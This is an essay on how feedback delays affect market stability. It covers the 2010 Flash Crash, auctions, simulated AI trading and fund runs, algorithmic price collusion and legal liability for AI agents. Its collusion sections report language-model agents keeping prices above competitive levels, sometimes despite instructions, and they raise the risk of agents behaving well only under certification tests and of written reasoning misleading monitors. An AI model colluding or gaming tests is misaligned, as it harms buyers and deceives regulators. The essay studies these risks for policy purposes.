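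In general, let *x*(*t*) be the deviation at step *t*, meaning how far something is from where it should be. At each step, a corrector removes a share *k* of the deviation as it stood *d* steps ago:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−*d*)

The deviation dies out only if

0 < *k* < 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)).

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this stability condition to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). The upper limit on the correction strength *k* is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. For a long delay of *d* steps, the limit is close to π/(2*d*+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest safe correction.

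We can derive the limit by trying a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = λ^*t*, which gives λ^(*d*+1) − λ^*d* + *k* = 0. The deviation dies out if every root λ has a size below 1. As *k* rises from zero, the first roots to reach size 1 are λ = e^(±iω), with ω = π/(2*d*+1). They reach it at *k* = 2sin(ω/2), which equals the limit above. At that value of *k*, the deviation keeps swinging without dying out and repeats every 4*d*+2 steps.

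Delayed corrections continue after the problem has gone, so they must be small to avoid making the swings worse. If the shop manager corrected 30% of the reported surplus instead of 80%, the two-day delay would leave the shop short by less than three crates, and the stock would then settle.

The model leaves out a lot, including the corrector's memory of past corrections. A manager who remembered yesterday's cut would not repeat it, so good prediction can make up for some delay.

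The model also assumes that a deviation stays the same size until someone corrects it, but in a crash, falling prices cause further falls. If the deviation grows by a share *g* per step when left alone, the equation becomes *x*(*t*+1) = (1+*g*)·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−*d*), and once *g* reaches 1/*d*, no value of *k* can bring the deviation back to zero. A corrector therefore has less than 100 minutes to respond to a problem that grows by 1% a minute, and less than 100 seconds if it grows by 1% a second. The faster problem is no harder if the corrector is also sixty times faster. If the corrector is too slow, somebody has to stop the growth, which is what a trading halt tries to do.

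Real corrections are rarely proportional to the deviation. Without that proportionality, a system that recovers from small shocks may not recover from large ones. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (2012) cites an example by Jiménez López, in which the delay is at least three steps. The example contradicts a long-held belief among researchers who model animal populations that recovery from small shocks implies recovery from large ones.

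### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Electronic markets were faster than human traders long before AI agents existed. Their best-documented failure, the US Flash Crash of 2010, lasted 36 minutes.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from the source of this account, the joint report of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

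High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, spent nine minutes buying many of the contracts and then three minutes selling aggressively, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Their selling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster because it was designed to treat heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. But by 2:45 the fast traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds.

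At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. A circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast, then stopped trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds. This one guarded against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the halt, traders could still add, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did each morning.

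Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The prices of individual shares moved even more. Many small investors had left stop orders with their brokers, and these now reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers hadn't expected anyone to accept. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

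CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited the halt with letting traders enter the orders that led to the rally. CME is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard, and the evidence comes from a single afternoon. Still, individual shares had no comparable pause, and some kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges to introduce a pause for individual shares.

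In five seconds, a person cannot work out what is happening in a market, but programs can submit new orders and an auction can match them at one price. So an automatic rule corrected a fault that had developed faster than people could follow, without diagnosing its cause.

In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price just before the price moved. The final version adds that these firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and nobody in this fast market was prepared to hold that many for long. The high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 net.

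### The speed race and the case for auctions

The crash was a rare emergency, but *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a fault in continuous trading that appears every day. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the E-mini rises in Chicago. Funds that track the same index trade in New York, and anyone still offering shares in one at the old price is now selling too cheaply. The seller's computer tries to cancel the offer before other computers can accept it.

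Budish and colleagues used data accurate to the millisecond to show that prices that move together on a human timescale stop doing so over very short intervals. The resulting gaps offer a small profit to whoever trades first, and they keep recurring however fast traders become. Each firm has to buy faster equipment because its rivals do, and once they all have it, none is ahead. Investors pay for this race because sellers who expect to be beaten to some trades quote everyone worse prices.

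The remedy is to hold auctions at short, fixed intervals. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous, and all trades take place at one price. Traders then gain almost nothing by being a microsecond early, but they still gain by offering a better price. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested an auction every second in the 2013 version of their paper and every tenth of a second in the version published in 2015. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues said they expected auctions to leave more orders waiting at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely. They also pointed out that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Computers take time to react too, so replacing people with machines shortens the feedback delay but does not eliminate it.

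Matteo Aquilina and colleagues studied messages to the London Stock Exchange, including orders that arrived too late to trade. They found that races between traders were frequent, lasted microseconds and accounted for a substantial share of trading volume.

Evidence on frequent auctions as a remedy is less favorable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reviews the Taiwan stock exchange's 2020 switch from frequent auctions to continuous trading. Small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices hardly improved. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more. In Europe, the markets regulator ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions followed a reference price set elsewhere, which means auctions of that kind depend on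 a continuous market to set prices.

Taiwan had shortened the interval between its auctions to five seconds by 2014, still fifty times longer than the tenth of a second proposed in 2015. Its experience therefore shows that slow auctions delay prices, but not whether very fast ones would. The American exchange IEX already uses a milder remedy, holding every incoming order for 350 microseconds.

### Simulated runs on a fund

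Crashes also depend on what traders expect each other to do, and those expectations may change when the traders are AI agents. In the European Central Bank bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in the place of mutual fund investors. Each agent chose whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. Early redemptions hurt the investors who stay, so it can be sensible to leave just because others are leaving.

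Whether the fund survived depended partly on economic fundamentals, roughly how well its investments were doing. If fundamentals were below one level, the fund failed whatever investors did, and if they were above a higher level, it survived even if all the investors left. In between, theory allows two outcomes. Investors all stay if they expect the others to stay, and all leave if they expect a run.

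Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which keep a running score for each action and update it by trial and error. When the investment carried a risk of default, they all redeemed, even with fundamentals strong enough for the fund to survive a full run. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect. Staying invested occasionally paid nothing, and each loss lowered its score, so the programs tried it less and had few chances to learn that it usually paid off. Without default risk, they switched between staying and leaving at a sharp threshold.

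The other investors were large language models. They never redeemed when fundamentals were strong, and default risk made little difference to their decisions because they reasoned about average returns. When fundamentals were in the middle range, they split unpredictably between redeeming and staying invested. Copies of one model, given identical instructions, formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The full working paper, *Ex Machina*, contrasts them with human investors, who often share conventions that help them coordinate. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fundamentals, the copies formed similar beliefs and acted much as theory predicts. The Q-learning programs still redeemed too much when given the same signals.

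In this simulation, the type of algorithm determined whether a run occurred, and nothing depended on the agents' speed. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one safeguard. A pause seems sensible when investors panic over a misjudgement they can reconsider, but it is harder to see how it would help with a Q-learning program that had learned to leave long before the pause began.

### Agents that err together

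Herding means that many traders do the same thing at once, because they copy each other or because they reason alike. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in June that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify price swings (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

Like the mistakes of shopping agents, traders' mistakes cancel out only as far as they differ. Suppose each trader's mistakes have variance σ² and any two traders' mistakes have correlation ρ. With *N* traders, the average mistake has variance

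(1−ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the part divided by *N* but not ρσ², which sets a floor. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated that floor by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of that variance. More capable models resembled each other more, though seven models are a small sample for establishing a trend. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similar the models were.

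It helps for agents to act alike when their shared judgement is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, and the more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the share's true value. Then they gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily they follow instructions.

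Other experiments give mixed results on how much language models herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. In another test, models copied the analyst ratings they were shown. No study in the survey applied the standard measures of herding to agents in live markets. Hadfield and Koh write that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to each other, which makes tests of single agents a poor guide to how groups behave.

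In June 2026, BIS began a larger test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, and BIS also plans to study how they behave under stress. The project has not yet reported results. Even good simulations have limits, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating them as a source of hypotheses about crashes.

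### Does speed alone break markets?

Someone who thinks so could argue that agents will always act faster than people can check them. Human corrections will then always come late, and a late correction either does too little or causes swings of its own. On this view, markets run by agents will be unstable however good each agent is. (Speed could also help sellers match each other's prices at once and keep them high, but that is a failure of competition and involves no crash.)

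The weak step in the argument is the assumption that people have to do the correcting. In 2010 a program did it in five seconds. But an automated corrector can also be too slow or monitor the wrong signal. In a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), 400 language-model agents crashed a market after one false headline. Each agent sold everything it had in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that American exchanges apply to individual shares, did not start in any of 300 runs, possibly because a price normally has to stay at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds before trading stops.

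Wang and Saxena found that two other safeguards prevented the crash. One froze orders automatically without consulting the language model, and the other enforced a fixed loss limit from outside the model. The same safeguards also helped when there was no false headline. Without them, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

These agents were slow by the standards of an exchange, because a language model takes far longer to reach a decision than a high-frequency trader's program. When it does react, it may sell everything at once. According to the delay formula, this combination of long delay and strong response is risky, but the simulated crash also required hundreds of agents to make the same choice.

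The record of fast markets is another reason for doubt. Research covered in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. It also found that high-frequency traders tended to trade against temporary pricing errors, so they helped correct prices most of the time. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that flash crashes probably do little damage to markets' ability to allocate resources and risks. But most of this evidence comes from narrow programs designed by separate firms, so it is a weaker guide to how millions of retail agents built on a handful of models would behave.

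Rules can also limit speed directly, as interval auctions and IEX's delay do, without requiring anyone to understand the traders. Short auctions may not be enough if the agents are clever, since batch clearing failed to protect slow traders from Claude agents in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. These rules are easiest to apply where every order passes through one exchange, and much harder to apply to agents that buy from thousands of websites. Passing them also takes time, which adds another feedback delay.

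The evidence suggests that speed alone did not cause these failures. In 2010, fast trading coincided with a very large sale and too few buyers. In the 2026 simulations, the agents' decisions were too similar, or the agents had learned the wrong lesson. Speed mainly shortened the time available to correct these problems.

### What a halt cannot undo

A trading halt stops new trades but doesn't undo earlier ones. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled only the trades made at prices 60% or more away from normal. An investor whose stop order sold a share at half its normal price therefore bore the loss, even though the price recovered within the hour. Cancelling more trades would have hurt the people on the other side, some of whom had already resold what they bought. CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, so that traders would know which trades would stand.

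A halt also cannot undo real losses. If a fund's investments have failed, stopping redemptions only changes who bears the loss and when. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event. Traders can absorb a mistaken order in seconds, but they need much longer to work out what a war or a bank failure means for prices.

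Trading halts can cause selling, because investors who expect one have a reason to sell first. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed the early closures on investors rushing to sell before trading stopped. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is exploring ways to shut off AI trading, which could create the same incentive if agents learn what triggers them. Switching off every AI trader at once would also remove buyers when they are most needed, as Brunnermeier argues.

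Outside finance, a pause can itself cause harm. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines a cascade in 2028 that begins with a minor fault at an internet company. Agents move their companies' work to other providers, whose own agents mistake the rush for an attack and shut newcomers out. Firms fall back on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Driverless cars then pull over and block ambulances. The story is fictional and requires several systems to fail in the same direction. But a stock exchange can close for an hour and reopen with an auction, while a hospital without power or a patient in a stranded ambulance cannot wait that long.

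## Competition between agents that learn to keep prices high

A market serves buyers only if sellers compete, because a seller who charges too much then loses customers to a cheaper one. When sellers stop undercutting each other, goods still change hands and prices still respond to shortages, but buyers overpay. They may never notice, because nobody shows them what the price would have been with competition.

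Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road always charge the same price. A passing driver can't tell why. The owners may have met and fixed the price, which is a cartel agreement and illegal in most countries. They may buy from the same refinery and pass on the same costs, which is harmless. Or they may never have spoken, but each knows that the other will match any cut within the hour, so neither cuts. This is tacit collusion, which means prices held above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between sellers.

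Human sellers usually find tacit collusion difficult, so competition authorities mostly look for evidence that people talked to each other. This part of the law therefore relies on a limitation that AI agents may not have.

### How many sellers can hold a price up

The textbook model has *n* equal sellers of identical goods. At some high price they earn a total profit of π per period, or π/*n* each. A seller who undercuts the rest by a cent gets every customer for one period and earns almost π. The others then cut their prices to cost and leave them there, so nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on a dollar of profit in the next period, compared with a dollar now. Keeping to the high price is worth

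(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(*n*(1−δ)),

while undercutting is worth π. The sellers can therefore hold the high price if

*n* ≤ 1/(1−δ).

With an interest rate of *r* per period, δ is 1/(1+*r*) and the limit is 1 + 1/*r*. At 10% a year, up to 11 sellers can hold a high price if they change prices once a year. If they change prices daily, *r* falls to 0.1/365 and the limit rises to about 3,650 sellers. The limit rises because a seller that cheats gains one day of extra sales instead of a year's, even though the sellers are no more patient. A short feedback delay therefore helps sellers discipline each other, just as it helps a market recover from a crash.

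The result can't be taken literally, because plenty of markets with far fewer than 3,650 sellers are competitive. The condition identifies when a high price can last, but in this model the competitive price can always last too. Sellers who don't talk still have to settle on one high price out of many. The model also leaves out random changes in demand, which make it hard to tell a rival's secret discount from a slow day. High profits attract new sellers, who have no share of the old arrangement to lose. A seller with lower costs than the rest usually wants a lower price and has less to fear from a price war. Fast repricing removes only one of these obstacles, so the question is whether agents can learn to overcome the others.

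### The early evidence

Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2020. Two programs sold similar products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price, was $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged $1.93. Each program picked from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. They could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

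In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices again. The researchers interpreted the second program's cut as punishment.

The first field evidence came from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised margins only in places with more than one station, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had merely been better at judging demand, stations without a local rival should have gained too. But researchers can't tell from price records how the software chose its prices, so the study is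 better evidence that competition weakened than of why it did.

### Punishment or poor learning

Agents might keep prices high because each would retaliate against a cut, or because they stopped trying cuts before discovering that some are profitable. Buyers pay too much in either case. Economists sometimes call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion, a distinction that *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) traces to later work by Calvano's group.

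In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off the learning and examined what the programs had learned. Prices averaged about $1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The apparent punishment showed up again, and in 92% of pairs a program did not profit from cutting its price for one period.

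But most programs also cut their prices after a rival *raised* its price, which makes little sense as punishment. The researchers then paired each program with a scripted seller that would cooperate until it was undercut and never again afterwards. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost the high profits available from cooperating. The researchers also calculated the best possible plan against each program's own partner, which would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. The threat of punishment deterred a clumsy one-off price cut but would not have deterred a well-planned one, and prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the better plan.

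When programs from different pairs met, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano's group had seen profits collapse in a similar way, then partly recover over tens of thousands of periods because their programs kept learning. Ten thousand periods take about 27 years if the programs set one price a day, but about a week if they set one a minute.

The remedy depends on why prices stay high. By the formula above, letting sellers change prices only once a month would cut the number of sellers who can sustain punishment from about 3,650 to 121. Batch clearing also slows sellers, though over much shorter intervals. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that auction formats and platform rules affect whether algorithms collude. Slower repricing wouldn't help if the cause is poor learning, and it might make the problem worse by giving programs fewer chances to experiment.

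Poor learning occurs in more than one experiment. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers can keep prices high indefinitely without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes research in which programs reached high prices even though they remembered too little to make a threat.

### Algorithms that trade

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both kinds of collusion in one simulated financial market. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes Q-learning programs that receive information about an asset's value and decide how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price against everyone with the same information, so a cartel would make more money by trading lightly.

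When other investors did little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously because a big price move would trigger aggressive trading by the other programs. When there was a lot of random trading, a few bad results led the programs to stop trading aggressively for good, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, they competed. Both forms of collusion made the market harder for other investors to trade in and made prices less informative. In a follow-up, programs able to plan ahead learned to push a price up together and profit from investors who follow trends.

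Such experiments seem a weaker guide to real markets than Goldstein suggests. Goldstein's reason for trusting them is that programs, unlike human subjects, don't behave differently because they are in a laboratory. But even if real traders use the same program, the market around it is different, and Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which real traders use which algorithms.

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied AI market makers, programs that quote the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Their HEC Paris summary, *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, reports that the programs sometimes quoted prices almost twice the competitive level, even after about a million simulated trades. The programs had learned poorly because the profit from undercutting a rival varied so much from trade to trade that they stopped trying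 it too soon. They might have needed billions of trades to learn better, and real markets change faster than that. Adding more programs narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices because more rivals made the gain from undercutting easier to detect.

A standard reform is to reduce the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, to make undercutting easier. US regulators have cut it from a penny to half a cent for some shares. In the simulations, smaller ticks sometimes widened the gap because the programs had more prices to test and tested each one less. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the opposite in a simulation of consumer goods. When the number of possible prices rose from 15 to 200, prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level. A regulator would have to test the change in each kind of market rather than rely on either simulation.

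### Language models told not to collude

A Q-learning program starts out pricing at random, which few firms could afford, while a language model can draw on some knowledge of business from its training. Sara Fish and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices when told only to maximise profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices rose further when Fish and colleagues inserted worries about price wars into the agents' written plans.

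Telling an agent not to collude may not prevent this, and in one experiment it raised prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model play Calvano's game for 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price of $1.47. When told to maximise profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average and captured 44% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. When they were also told to avoid collusion, including tacit collusion, the price rose to $1.90. Adding Wikipedia's description of a cartel to the instructions raised it to $2.07, which is more than a monopolist would charge.

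Riemer and colleagues conclude that collusion persists despite instructions, but their profit figures only weakly support this. Successful collusion raises sellers' profits, yet with the instruction, the agents' share of that extra profit fell to 19%, with a margin of error of 28 percentage points, so it may have been zero. These agents seem confused, and their confusion made buyers pay more. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, charged $1.55 without the instruction and $1.47 with it, exactly the competitive price.

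Keppo and colleagues found that two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 on average. Telling them not to collude lowered the average to $1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price. So the instruction can work on capable models, but firms have little reason to give it, and an authority would struggle to check that they had.

More troublingly, seven language models that judged the small model's written reasoning all failed to detect changes in its pricing. Riemer and colleagues had produced these changes by altering the model's internal activations while it reasoned, which moved its average price anywhere between $1.49 and $1.77. Because they deliberately created the mismatch between reasoning and price, the experiment shows that written reasoning can mislead an investigator, but not how often it would.

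Most of these tests use identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using larger DeepSeek models in a similar game.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about today's profit | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |
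| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agents had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, at which the simple formula would let 20 sellers collude, but five failed to do so in 1,000 rounds. They seem to have found it harder to settle on a common price than to resist the temptation to cheat. The results for mismatched sellers are less reassuring with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, and this fell only to 36% when the sellers differed in patience and 42% when they differed in data.

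### Why the law looks for an agreement

Cartel law punishes agreements, so investigators look for evidence of communication, such as meetings, phone calls or emails. The law focuses on agreements partly because a court can order sellers not to conspire but can hardly order them to ignore a competitor's prices. Tacit coordination without communication is therefore generally lawful, and so are high prices set by programs that never communicate, as *Learning to Charge More* explains.

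The code of learning agents may contain no evidence of collusion. Goldstein told *Fortune* that the researchers knew exactly what was in their programs' code and that none of it referred to collusion (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*). In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed changing the law to identify collusion by strategies that reward cooperation and punish price cuts, but this test would miss agents that keep prices high through poor learning.

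Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerated tacit collusion only because it was rare and unstable among people, and that this reason no longer holds with AI. They would require firms to prove in simulated markets that an agent prices competitively before they use it. An agent that recognised the test might price competitively only during the test, a risk the researchers compare to Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Punishing high prices directly would be difficult too, because nobody knows the competitive price outside a simulation and a high price may just reflect high costs.

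### Cases and rules in late 2026

American cases on pricing algorithms have so far rested on an alleged agreement. In the Topkins case, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply them, so the software was only a tool for an ordinary cartel.

The biggest dispute concerns RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024 over its use of competitors' sensitive data and has since settled. A group of states says the settlement doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Law360's *Renters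 Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* indicates that the money comes from landlords. Washington, D.C.'s own case was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

These settlements leave open the hardest question, which is whether the law covers separate agents that learn to keep prices high. RealPage's critics could point to a shared supplier and pooled data, but two shops using separate agents have neither. A 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 325, moves slightly closer to covering such shops. It makes it easier for plaintiffs to bring collusion cases without direct evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not ban tacit collusion.

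European Union law may allow authorities to act against companies that keep prices high without an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and concerted practices between companies, while Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold collectively. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* on 3 September 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the guidelines note that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination but say that action may sometimes be justified, for instance where algorithms are involved.

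That is a fairly weak signal, because the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, whereas high prices tend to attract them. The guidelines also bind only the Commission, though they may guide national courts, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* points out.

### Would it happen in real markets?

Much of the evidence comes from Q-learning, but the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little sign that firms rely on it for pricing. Training time is one likely reason. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair of programs for two million periods, which would take nearly 5,500 years at one price a day and almost four years at one a minute. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the program would meet unfamiliar rivals in the market, and the swapped-partner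 results suggest that most of the collusion would vanish. I therefore find Q-learning collusion implausible in grocery pricing and more plausible in financial markets, where programs trade many times a second.

This objection mostly does not apply to language models. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two patient agents settled on a high price after about 195 rounds, which is about six and a half months if they set prices daily.

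Differences between sellers offer better protection against high prices while they last, but pricing agents may be quite similar if most shops rent them from a few suppliers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one also barely lowered prices; the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Real markets are also more complicated than a game with one product and fixed costs. Random swings in demand don't seem to help buyers much. Riemer and colleagues added noise of up to 50%, and the agents' extra profit hardly changed. A new seller entering the market should matter more, because it increases competition and is unfamiliar to the existing agents.

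Buyers will have agents too, and these can compare thousands of offers. This should reduce high prices that survive only because people don't shop around. It does less against high prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them, because the formula already assumes that every buyer switches at once to the cheapest seller. Better search makes undercutting more profitable, but it also makes the price war that follows more harmful to sellers. Public price comparisons also let sellers spot each other's cuts sooner.

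Buyers' agents could do more to keep prices down by changing how they buy. If they pooled 100 days of purchases into a single order, a seller who undercut to win it would gain 100 days of sales before rivals could respond. The largest number of sellers that could keep prices high would then fall from about 3,650 to 37. Buyers' agents could also ask for private quotes, so that rival sellers never see the discount. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding past prices from one of the two sellers cut the overcharge from 22% to 7%.

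## Legal responsibility when the actor can be copied, replaced or deleted

Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement mostly break no law. Other agents may do things that are plainly illegal when people do them, such as lying to a customer or breaking into a network. A court then needs somebody to hold responsible. An AI agent is an awkward defendant because its owner can copy it in seconds and delete it before anyone complains, and because it usually owns nothing.

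### What a court needs from a defendant

When a driver hits a parked car and leaves, the police can still find the same person a month later. A court can take the driver's wages or savings and, for a serious offence, send the driver to prison. It can also judge from what the driver did and said whether the collision was deliberate, careless or unavoidable. So the law relies on people having one lasting identity, something to lose, and intentions that others can judge.

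Legal rules differ in how much they depend on the actor's state of mind. A party who breaks a contract generally owes compensation whatever they intended. In negligence cases, courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a "reasonable person". Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, means acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. AI agents should therefore cause more trouble for criminal law than for contract law.

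It also matters who owes the duty. Suppose a travel company's agent tells customers that a ticket is refundable when it isn't. The agent might have a duty not to make false statements, the travel company, as principal, a duty to honour what the agent promised, and the developer a duty to take reasonable care that its agents don't lie. The developer could have met its duty with careful testing even though the travel company still owes the refund.

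At present, only the two companies can have legal obligations. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights, whereas a company is a legal person and has both. People who develop, possess, deploy or use agents could have their own duties.

### The deterrence sum

If an illegal act earns $1,000 and inspectors catch 5% of such acts, a fine must exceed $1,000/0.05, or $20,000, to deter it. If agents then increase the number of acts from 100 to 100,000 and inspectors still catch only five, the chance of punishment falls to 0.005% and the fine must exceed $20 million.

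Hardly anyone could pay a $20 million fine. A fine can't take more than the violator has, so if the violator has *W* and gains *g* from each act, inspectors must catch at least *g*/*W* of the acts to deter them. For an owner with $50,000 and a gain of $1,000 per act, that is 2%, or 2,000 of the 100,000 acts. At the actual rate of 0.005%, a fine that took everything would cost this owner an average of $2.50 per act. Fines can't deter an agent that owns nothing, however often inspectors catch it. A large company could pay $20 million, but American courts can strike down fines grossly out of proportion to the offence.

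The sum looks very different if one company's agents committed all 100,000 acts and records connect them. If each act separately has a 0.005% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors discover at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^100,000 ≈ 99.3%.

Once inspectors find one act, they can find the rest from the records, and a fine of about $1,007 per act is enough. Knowing that the same company was behind every act can therefore replace a huge amount of inspection.

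Such records help much less if 100,000 households each have an agent that committed the act once. But those agents may all run on the same model, so investigators who discover one case could trace it to a developer who can correct every copy. That is a good reason to put duties on developers as well as owners.

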